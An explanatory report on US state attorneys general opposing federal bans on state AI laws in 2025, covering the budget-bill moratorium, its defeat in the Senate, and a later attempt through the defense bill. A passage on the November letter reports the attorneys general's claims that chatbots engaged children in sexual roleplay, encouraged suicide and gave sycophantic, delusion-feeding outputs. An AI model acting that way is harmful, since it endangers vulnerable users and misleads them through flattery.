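# State attorneys general against federal bans on state AI laws, 2025–2026

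## The ten-year ban on state AI laws and its defeat in the Senate

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Forty state and territorial attorneys general, from both parties, asked Congress to remove the clause. Senate Republicans rewrote it as a condition on broadband grants, but on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike it, and the bill became law three days later without it.

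A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who enforces its consumer protection law and can sue companies on the public's behalf. The main tool for this is the state's law against unfair or deceptive acts and practices (UDAP). Legislatures write UDAP laws in general terms, without listing the products or technologies they cover. An attorney general can therefore sue over false claims about a chatbot much as over false claims about a used car, unless federal law prevents it.

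Federal law can displace state law through what is called preemption. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) explains that the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution allows this when the two conflict. The ten-year ban, usually called the moratorium, differed from the usual case because it came with no federal rule for state law to conflict with.

The moratorium was in a budget bill because of the Senate's voting rules. Opponents can filibuster an ordinary bill, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes; Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, but the Byrd rule limits what such a bill may contain. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), written by opponents of the measure, explains that any senator may object to an "extraneous" provision, the presiding officer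 rules on the advice of the parliamentarian (the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on procedure), and waiving the ruling takes 60 votes. A ban on enforcing state laws does not look much like a budget measure, so its supporters needed to connect it to federal money.

### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its proposal on May 11 and approved it on May 14, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Section 43201 first provided $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI, then set out the moratorium. In the committee's version, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* (2025) as reported on May 20, no state or political subdivision could enforce "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. The U.S. House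 of Representatives' *H.R. 1* in its final House form, passed two days later, covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" the same three things. It also applied only to models and systems that had "entered into interstate commerce", a limit that would probably have excluded very little commercial software.

The clause would have barred state officials from enforcing AI laws until 2035. It repealed nothing, and legislatures could have kept passing AI laws. But for an attorney general, whose job is enforcement, such a ban differs little in practice from repeal.

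The section set no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked. It put no duties on AI companies and gave no agency the job of supervising them, and the $500 million was for the government's own software. Copeland and Krawiec (2025), in *State AI Laws Survive the One Big Beautiful Bill*, report that members of both parties criticized the ban for this reason. Hung goes further and argues that the clause strained the limits of permissible preemption because it shut out state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law. Hung also argues that calling it "field preemption" (Congress taking over a whole subject) did not remove the doubts under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. No court had to decide the question.

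The definitions were broad. An "artificial intelligence system" was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that operated "in whole or in part" using AI, so a single AI component would have been enough. An "automated decision system" was any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issued a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". The process did not have to involve AI, and a conventional credit score appears to meet the definition.

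The House-passed text had two exceptions. One, which the committee's version lacked, left in force any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. The other set three conditions for a law to survive:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, help its deployment, or streamline permits and similar procedures so that people adopt AI more easily.
- It imposes no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability and so on), unless federal law imposes that requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with comparable functions.
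- It imposes no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

A generally applicable law treats AI like any other product or conduct, as a ban on fraud does. But the drafters joined the exception's conditions with "and". Taken literally, a law had to meet all of them, and a fraud statute would fail because no legislature passed one in order to promote AI. The words about generally applicable laws would then have almost no effect. If "and" is read as "or", any law without a fee would meet the last condition, and the exception would leave little of the ban in force. The drafters most likely intended that a law could survive either by promoting AI or by being generally applicable, with the limit on fees attached to both. Senate drafters later rearranged the paragraphs in roughly that way, but the House did not pass that arrangement.

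### Four laws under the clause

The ban would have blocked laws requiring businesses to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Utah has had such a law since May 2024, and Copeland and Krawiec note that businesses that break it face fines under consumer protection law. The disclosure requirement applies only to generative AI, so it does not treat comparable non-AI systems "in the same manner". Its purpose is to inform customers, not to speed adoption, and a consumer protection fine would not ordinarily count as a criminal penalty. A narrower case under the state's UDAP law might have survived if a company had actively deceived someone about whether a human was answering.

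The ban would also have blocked most limits on rent-setting algorithms. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis are among the cities with such laws, according to Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee (in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). Software that analyzes market data and recommends a rent to a landlord closely fits the definition of an automated decision system. The American Economic Liberties Project's *House Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025) named RealPage, which sells such software, among the companies it expected the bill to shield. A state could instead have tried forbidding landlords to pool confidential data to set prices by any means. It is unclear whether that would have worked, because the exception compares AI with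 other "models and systems", and landlords who collude by telephone are not using a comparable system. Any criminal penalties would have remained enforceable.

The right to opt out of automated decisions is usually one provision in a larger privacy statute. Cantwell counts 17 states, including Texas, Tennessee and Virginia, that let consumers refuse "profiling", the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health or economic situation. The ban would probably have made the opt-out unenforceable but left the rest of the statute in force, assuming courts could sever the two. *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reaches this result, though its conclusion about biometric data laws is less certain. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup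 in *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025) that the ban was so sweeping that states could not count on courts to spare their privacy laws.

An ordinary UDAP statute would most likely have survived, at least in routine use, because it does not mention AI and forbids the same deception whatever technology the seller uses. Arguably, it does not "regulate" AI at all and so needs no exception. The R Street Institute is a free-market think tank that supported the later compromise. Its *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* treats the ban's reach over general laws as an open question, and adds that courts might settle an ambiguity in the states' favor because they presume against preemption.

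Attorneys general still had two reasons to worry. One was the "and" problem. The other was that companies might challenge specific demands based on a general statute. If an attorney general had argued that selling a chatbot without certain safety tests was an unfair practice, the company could have replied that this was a design requirement that no comparable non-AI system had to meet. A similar problem arose in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), where the Supreme Court held that the federal law deregulating airlines blocked states from using their general consumer protection statutes against allegedly deceptive fare advertisements. The airline law preempts state rules "relating to" fares, which is broader language than the moratorium's, so the case shows the risk but does not establish that courts would have read the moratorium the same way.

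### The Senate's broadband version

The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). The flat ban was likely to fail in the Senate under the Byrd rule, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, championed a different mechanism. On June 5, Senate Republicans released text that would deny federal broadband money to states that regulated AI, the Associated Press reported. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. BEAD was a $42.45 billion program that would receive another $500 million under the bill, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

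In principle, this let a state keep its AI laws if it went without the money. How free that choice was depended on how much money was at stake, which senators disagreed about for most of June. Cruz said only the new $500 million carried the condition. Axios reported in *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) that Democratic staff on the Commerce Committee believed the whole $42 billion was at risk. A state that had already planned its rural networks around BEAD grants could hardly have turned down the larger sum.

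The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision in a ruling announced on Saturday, June 21. By then the drafters had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million for AI infrastructure agreements, which Axios' sources said had helped it through the review. Within days MacDonough reopened the question and asked for a rewrite. On June 27 she cleared the provision again, ruling that it complied "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", according to a Senate Democrats' release quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

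The bill's text does not seem to have been revised to comply with that ruling. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) judged that a court would most likely read the plain text as covering all $42.45 billion, and they thought the bill still had this problem on the afternoon of June 30. Cantwell also argued that even if the condition applied only to new money, the Secretary of Commerce might refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state accepted that money.

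Arnold and Bullock also found a problem that affected attorneys general more directly. The Senate text still provided that no state "may enforce" such a law, and it did not make loss of funds the only penalty. They concluded that private companies could probably invoke the moratorium. A company expecting a lawsuit could ask a federal court to declare the state law unenforceable, and one already being sued could raise the moratorium as a defense. A state that took the money would therefore have exposed its cases to challenge by defendants for as long as the moratorium lasted.

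### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had criticized the provision. She wanted it not to affect laws on child sexual abuse material or Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists against imitation of their voices. On Sunday, June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz that cut the pause from ten years to five and gave examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep enforcing. These included laws on child online safety and on a person's name, image and voice, and the deal explicitly named laws on unfair or deceptive acts or practices.

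The deal thus explicitly exempted UDAP laws, but it also added a new requirement that exempt laws address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued the same evening, in *The AI Moratorium*, that this requirement probably defeated the purpose of the exemptions. A comma separates the phrase from the items before it, which suggests that it qualifies all of them. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden is almost by definition disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock expected extensive litigation in any event, since "undue" had no settled meaning in this context.

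The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which supports the deal, argues that generally applicable laws, including UDAP statutes, were exempt all along and that the deal only named some of them. That is a fair account of what the sponsors intended, but it does not answer the objection. Earlier drafts had not asked whether a general law's burden on AI was "undue", and the deal would have let defendants argue that it was. Cantwell pointed to the suit that dozens of attorneys general were already pursuing against Meta over the design of its social media platforms. The recommendation algorithms at issue could count as automated decision systems, and Meta could have called the states' demands an undue burden.

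Blackburn abandoned the compromise about a day later, before the vote, and with Cantwell's support offered an amendment to strike the whole section. She told the Senate that "we can't block states from standing in the gap" until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online (quoted in Copeland and Krawiec). The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 during an all-night session of amendment votes, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, against. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) logged the result at 4:24 a.m. on July 1.

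The margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Cruz, the provision's sponsor, also voted to strike it once it was plainly lost. Some Republicans had more limited objections: they valued their own states' AI laws or disliked the threat to broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn's reasoning left room for preemption once federal protections existed. Although Hung and others describe the vote as being on the House's outright ban, the Senate struck a weaker version tied to broadband money. That makes the defeat more striking in one respect, since even the weaker version lost its sponsor's vote.

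The Senate passed the rest of the bill at 12:02 that afternoon, 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House agreed to the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 votes to 214, and President Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt to pass a ban on state AI laws, possibly in the annual defense policy bill.

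## The letter of forty attorneys general and the arguments on each side

On May 16, 2025, two days after the House committee approved the moratorium, forty attorneys general asked Congress to reject it. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) sent their letter to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, including Speaker Mike Johnson. Two Democrats, Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont, led the effort with two Republicans, John Formella of New Hampshire and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee.

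### Who signed

The 40 signatures came from 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. The list in the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) also totals 40. Some press counts are wrong. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reported 49 signatures, and Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* gave 37, which is the number of states alone.

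Twenty-three of the signatories were Democrats and fifteen were Republicans. The other two, from the territories, count as independents under the method that *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, from the law firm Cohen Seglias, applied to a later letter. Besides Formella and Skrmetti, the Republicans included Tim Griffin of Arkansas, Todd Rokita of Indiana, Kris Kobach of Kansas, Liz Murrill of Louisiana, Dave Yost of Ohio, Derek Brown of Utah and Jason Miyares of Virginia.

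Thirteen states did not sign: Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Kentucky, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Texas, West Virginia and Wyoming. All thirteen had Republican attorneys general, so every Democratic state attorney general signed, along with 15 of the 28 Republicans. Not signing did not necessarily mean supporting the moratorium. Ken Paxton of Texas did not sign, but Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican legislator who wrote the state's new AI law, expected Paxton to enforce it actively, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025).

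### What the attorneys general argued

The attorneys general first pointed to what states were already doing about known harms. They listed six kinds of law:

- laws against AI-generated explicit material
- laws against deepfakes that mislead voters or consumers
- protections for renters against rent-setting algorithms
- limits on spam calls and texts
- duties to tell consumers when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI
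- protections for a person's identity in endorsements and other AI-generated content

They also cited the states' general privacy laws, many of which let people opt out of important automated decisions and require companies to assess the risks of automated processing.

Some of these laws are quite specific. Arizona imposes a civil penalty for deceptive deepfakes of a candidate that carry no disclosure within 90 days of an election, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, prepared by Senator Cantwell's office. According to Insurance Journal, California requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they are interacting with AI, and bars health plans from using AI instead of doctors to decide whether care is medically necessary.

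The letter is less precise about how much law was at stake. Its footnotes cite enacted statutes alongside bills that legislatures were still considering, so readers cannot tell from them how many protections consumers would have lost. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the House later added an exception for laws with criminal penalties. That exception would have saved many of the laws on explicit deepfakes. According to Cantwell's summary, states could still have prosecuted people for distributing such images, but victims would have lost their right to sue under these laws.

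The attorneys general's second argument was that the moratorium would block state laws without putting any regulatory scheme in their place, "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI" (quoted in StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject 'irresponsible' state AI law moratorium*). They were right that the bill set no federal rules, but "entirely unprotected" was an overstatement, because laws that do not mention AI also protect people from it.

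Third, they argued that Congress had been slow before. It had not passed comprehensive rules on data privacy or dealt with the harms of social media, and states had acted in its absence. The attorneys general expected the same with AI. "Technology moves fast and Congress moves slow," Skrmetti said in an interview for The Washington Stand's *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans 'Manipulated'* (2025), published by the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. Even if Congress had eventually acted, a law passed in the sixth year of a ten-year ban would have come after five years in which states could not respond to new products.

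Finally, the moratorium would have stopped the attorneys general from enforcing state AI laws, a task state legislatures had mostly given to them. It would have taken away consumers' rights under those laws and the attorneys general's power to defend them. The signatories had an institutional interest in making this argument. In Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025), Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped draft the moratorium, said it was "not shocking" that states would oppose losing some of their authority. Their institutional interest is a fair reason to check their claims, but it does not show that the claims are wrong.

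The attorneys general acknowledged AI's importance to national security and the value of American leadership, and they offered to work with Congress on federal regulation along lines that a group of attorneys general had recommended in June 2023. That group had sent a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that was asking how to hold AI developers accountable. The group called for a federal framework with concurrent enforcement, which lets state attorneys general enforce a federal law alongside federal agencies. It reasoned that consumers already take their complaints to state offices, which can pursue cases too small for a federal agency.

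The signatories objected to a ban on state AI laws without a federal law to replace them, which is a narrower position than a general defense of state power. They would presumably have viewed a federal law differently if they could enforce it themselves. But letting both state and federal authorities enforce a law only settles who may sue, and Congress would still have had to decide whether states could keep stricter rules.

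### Conflicting state rules and their costs

Supporters of the moratorium worried most about a "patchwork" of state laws. In *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), law scholar Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute counted a thousand AI bills introduced in a little over four months. Obernolte cited the same number in committee. Thierer had first proposed an AI moratorium in 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

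Most bills fail, so a count of bills is a poor measure of what companies must obey. The supporters' count and the letter's footnotes shared this flaw, since both relied on pending bills to show how far the law already reached. StateScoop cited a tally by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which 26 states had adopted at least 75 AI measures that year. That tally does not show how many of the measures conflicted, and a company can often satisfy two different laws by following the stricter one.

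Cruz also argued that one state could end up setting AI rules for the whole country, in a one-page June summary quoted in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025). This claim needs different evidence from the claim about conflicting rules, because conflict requires many states to act, while a single state can dominate if its market is large enough that companies adopt its rules everywhere. Carnegie Endowment (2025) tested Cruz's claim that September and found no state about to set national policy across AI. Only Colorado had passed a sweeping law with extensive duties for developers, other states had declined to follow it, and Colorado's own leaders were considering changes. Carnegie judged that preempting everything was "likely unnecessary for now", but thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of AI models, a national industry in which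 the federal government was building expertise.

The Center for American Progress replied more generally that most interstate commerce already takes place under state laws that vary. Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, made much the same point to the Associated Press. This shows that businesses can survive varying laws, but not that they can do so cheaply, and the cost was what worried smaller companies.

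The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, said that complying with many state regimes "on a paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* includes this statement and a similar one from the US Chamber of Commerce. The argument is plausible because legal advice costs roughly the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand, so the small company pays more per customer. But the collection includes no figure for the burden.

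Thierer told a House subcommittee on May 21 that European businesses spent about 40% of their IT budgets on regulatory compliance, citing the Wall Street Journal, and that two-thirds of them did not understand their obligations under the EU AI Act. These figures are weak support for the argument about conflicting laws, because the AI Act is one law for the whole European Union. Companies' confusion about it is evidence that demanding or unclear rules are costly, whoever writes them. Sean Heather of the US Chamber told the same hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI individually. But the European Union had written a common law to replace national ones, and the attorneys general said Washington had not.

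The letter barely addresses compliance costs. The attorneys general said that states had developed their laws over years with advice from industry as well as consumers, but a legislature can consult every company in its state and still pass a law that conflicts with a neighboring state's.

### Interstate commerce and China

Obernolte argued that Congress had a duty to act because AI products cross state borders and Article I of the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). The two sides disagreed less about Congress's power than the debate suggested. Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, who had signed the letter, said a month later that "we all recognize" the federal government's ability to preempt state regulation of AI. He objected to using it "when there's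 no other protections at the federal level", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

Obernolte also argued that the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" the $500 million for AI in federal computer systems, because no agency operating in every state could comply with a thousand different bills, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). This argument tied the ban to the budget, but it was weak in practical terms. States generally cannot regulate federal agencies directly, so any burden would have fallen mainly on the companies that sold them software, and protecting those sales did not require a ban on enforcing state AI laws against companies in general.

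Cruz focused mainly on competition with China. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that if the United States lost the AI race, China would hold "the dominant economic position for the next generation". He compared AI with the early internet, when the Clinton administration chose light regulation and American companies outgrew their European rivals. Insurance Journal reported that Google called the moratorium "an important first step" toward protecting national security and American leadership in AI.

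The attorneys general accepted the goal. Skrmetti wrote in late June that he recognized "the risks of both overregulation at home and competition from China" and still opposed the revised text. The two sides disagreed about whether state laws were slowing American companies enough to matter, and neither offered a measurement. The internet comparison gives Cruz's argument some support, but American and European technology companies in the 1990s differed in many ways besides regulation, including access to capital and the size of the home market. A law against deepfakes of candidates, or one requiring a chatbot to identify itself, also seems unlikely to have much effect on a race with China. The argument is stronger against a state law that restricts how companies train or release their most capable models, but the moratorium did not distinguish between these kinds of law.

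### Would general law have been enough?

Responding to the letter, Obernolte told Privacy Daily that the drafters had "specifically carved out exemptions" for broad rules such as consumer protection. He said states could still enforce laws against deceptive business practices "as long as they don't specifically target artificial intelligence", and called the attorneys general's argument on this point "spurious".

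Guidance from three attorneys general's offices that signed the letter supports his argument. The R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* quotes the Massachusetts office as saying in 2024 that existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Frazier pointed to similar guidance from the attorneys general of California and New Jersey (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*). If general law already covers AI, residents of those states would not have been "entirely unprotected" without the newer statutes.

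Existing federal law would also still apply under a moratorium. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who opposed the moratorium, told the House subcommittee that Amazon had settled federal claims that it kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa speaker indefinitely. Amazon had defended keeping the recordings as useful for developing AI. The government brought the case under a children's privacy law and did not need an AI statute.

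Skrmetti more or less conceded the point on June 18, at a press conference with Blackburn and Cantwell. He named two price-fixing cases, against RealPage over rents and against Agri Stats, a company that supplies data to meat and poultry producers. He said traditional laws "clearly encompass this behavior" and the states "would have an argument" under the moratorium's exception. But he said this was not enough, because AI products might develop in ways that existing tools could not reach, and because large companies would argue that the moratorium blocked any consumer protection case against a product with an AI component. The second reason is better supported, given the drafting problems in the House text.

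General law also provides some protections poorly. A fraud statute lets an attorney general sue after a company has deceived someone, but it does not usually require the company to test a hiring system for bias beforehand or to tell a patient that no human wrote a message. More than 140 civil rights and consumer groups argued in their own letter to Congress, which StateScoop quotes, that without transparency rules, regulators might be unable to learn enough about an AI system to enforce even general laws against it.

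Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, thought states could solve this by rewriting their laws to require every similar system to disclose its key characteristics, whether or not it used AI. This would work for some disclosure rules, but it would also put duties on companies whose ordinary software had caused no trouble. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favored relying on general law, warned that if a state updated an old statute to make clear that it covered violations committed with AI, a court might decide that the statute's primary purpose was now to regulate AI. Cato suggested that Congress clarify this.

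The attorneys general exaggerated what consumers would lose, but Obernolte also overstated how much the exception settled. His condition that a law must not specifically target AI confirmed that most of the six kinds of law in the letter would be blocked unless they carried criminal penalties.

### Why a ban before a federal standard?

Supporters said that Congress needed time. The Consumer Technology Association wanted to give it "space" to write a unified framework, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said a pause "prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast". The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* added that inconsistent state rules would discourage investment in the meantime, and that federal agencies were already building tools for oversight. The argument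 for a pause has some merit, because once companies have built their products around state rules and officials have staffed offices to enforce them, a later Congress may find those rules hard to displace.

State laws did not prevent Congress from legislating, and the ban would have removed one reason for it to act. Companies that want relief from state laws have an incentive to support a federal law that replaces them, and a ten-year ban would have given them that relief before Congress passed one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but thought the moratorium would further discourage Congress from acting. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez noted that a bipartisan House task force, led in part by Obernolte, had spent two years on AI proposals and that Congress had enacted none of them.

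Some Republicans gave the attorneys general further reason for doubt. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported that Senator John Cornyn of Texas was unsure Congress could pass anything that "would keep up with the evolving technology". Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, reportedly liked the idea of a moratorium but wanted a shorter one. A shorter moratorium would have met part of the objection, and one that ended unless Congress passed a standard would have met more of it. Supporters never fully explained why the moratorium had to last ten years if its purpose was to give Congress time to write a law.

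### Who defeated the moratorium

The office of North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, overstated the attorneys general's influence when it said in November 2025 that a bipartisan group of them had "successfully defeated" the moratorium (North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025)). The House passed the moratorium six days after their letter. According to Nguyen, Cruz still appeared to have the votes in the Senate on the morning of June 30, six weeks after the letter.

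Many others had joined the opposition by then. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress against the ban, as did state legislators from all 50 states. Capriglione took his objections to Cornyn and to Cruz's staff. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed the ban. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that tying the ban to broadband grants backfired because it let opponents warn states that they could lose far more than the new $500 million.

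A few Republicans led the opposition to the ban on the final day. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, and Steve Bannon, a podcaster and former Trump aide, urged listeners to call their senators about what they called "AI amnesty", and Davis lobbied the White House to stay neutral. Bannon says he assured Blackburn that she did not have to compromise, but her office denies that he persuaded her to leave the deal with Cruz. Thierer, who was on the losing side, told the Associated Press that hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor" (AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)).

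The Senate vote count is another reason to limit the credit given to the letter. If all 47 Democrats voted to strike the ban, opponents needed four Republicans, and by late evening they had Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Susan Collins of Maine. The attorneys general of Missouri and Kentucky had not signed the letter, so Hawley and Paul evidently did not need their support to oppose the ban.

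The attorneys general have their best claim to influence in Tennessee. Skrmetti co-led the letter, planned briefings for senators of both parties, and appeared with Senator Marsha Blackburn in June. Just before she reached her compromise with Cruz, he publicly rejected the revised Senate text, saying that it still put the ELVIS Act at risk. When she abandoned the compromise, she defended the states' role in much the same terms as the letter. *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her office, carried a statement from Skrmetti. She had her own long record on children's safety and musicians' rights, so none of this proves that he changed her mind, but it probably made her position easier to hold against her party's leaders.

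Arkansas Attorney General Griffin's account is more modest than North Carolina's. In *Attorney General Griffin Applauds Removal of AI Regulatory Moratorium*, he mentions joining the letter, applauds the Senate's vote, and thanks his state's two Republican senators for their help.

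## The second letter, against a ban in the defense bill

In November 2025, House Republican leaders, backed by President Trump, tried again to ban state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. On November 25, thirty-six attorneys general asked Congress to keep the ban out of the bill, although the ban's sponsors had not published any text. A week later, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise signaled that the attempt had failed. Congress passed the defense bill in December without a ban.

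### The attempt to use the defense bill

Congress passes an NDAA every year, so members often try to attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. On November 17, Scalise told Punchbowl News that House leaders were "still looking at trying to do that" with a ban on state AI laws, according to an article reproduced by Tech Oversight (2025), a group critical of large technology companies. The next evening Trump wrote on social media that Congress should "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump had not directly commented in public on the summer's moratorium. In *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, Duball thought his endorsement might win over Republicans who had opposed the moratorium.

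The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, so the drafters did not have to connect the ban to federal money. But senators can filibuster the bill, so Republicans needed some Democratic votes. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, urged their colleagues to oppose any defense bill containing the moratorium, telling them that Democrats had "direct control" over whether it became law, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025).

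Several versions of the ban were circulating by November 20. Axios' sources described proposals ranging from language that mirrored California's new AI law to limited preemption. Negotiators later discussed leaving states some authority over children's safety and transparency, according to a TechCrunch report in BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some drafts would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. But Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described the failed proposal as overriding most state AI laws without any new federal framework. The difference mattered because the attorneys general's main complaint in May had been that Congress was offering nothing in place of state law.

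### What was new in the letter

The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) sent the letter to congressional leaders. John Formella of New Hampshire, who had co-led the May letter, led this one with Letitia James of New York, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah. With no bill to analyze, they argued against a broad moratorium that, in the words of NAAG's release, would stop states from "enacting or enforcing" AI laws. The May clause had covered only enforcement.

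NAAG's summary lists almost the same kinds of state law as the May letter, but the attorneys general emphasized different harms. They wrote that chatbots and AI "companions" were engaging children in sexual roleplay, encouraging suicide, promoting eating disorders and suggesting that children put the AI ahead of friends and family. They also wrote that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, which flatter users or feed false beliefs, were pushing people toward mental illness, self-harm and violence. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 36 other AGs defend states' right to regulate AI* quotes these passages at length.

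The second letter also put new emphasis on scams. Criminals can now clone a voice or generate a convincing social media profile. The North Carolina Department of Justice mentioned "grandparent scams", in which a caller typically poses as a relative who urgently needs money. News reports of such cases gave the attorneys general good reason for concern, but individual cases do not show how common the harms are or which state laws would prevent them.

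The attorneys general used these examples to argue that AI requires "agile regulatory responses" and that with 50 states experimenting, everyone could learn "from what works and what does not". California gave some support to the claim that states act faster, having enacted transparency rules for developers of the most advanced models in September, while Congress was still holding hearings on chatbots. But a law passed quickly is not necessarily well designed, and Colorado's attorney general was already asking for changes to his own state's AI law.

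Attorneys general also had tools that did not depend on new statutes. In August, a coalition demanded that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and other companies adopt safeguards for chatbots that talk to children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025). In the joint letter, as summarized in Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*, the attorneys general described specific, "narrowly tailored" laws as a complement to the states' existing laws against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP). This position was more careful than the claim in May that a moratorium would leave Americans "entirely unprotected".

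The focus on children had a tactical weakness, because Congress could have exempted child safety laws and kept the rest of the ban. Trump had already said a federal standard could protect children. Such an exemption would not have addressed the attorneys general's concerns about scams against older people or delusions among adults.

### How the signatories changed

The November letter had four fewer signatures than the one in May. Cohen Seglias counts 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents from the territories.

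| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| States | 37 | 32 |
| District of Columbia | 1 | 1 |
| Territories | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **40** | **36** |
| Democrats | 23 | 22 |
| Republicans | 15 | 11 |
| Independents | 2 | 3 |

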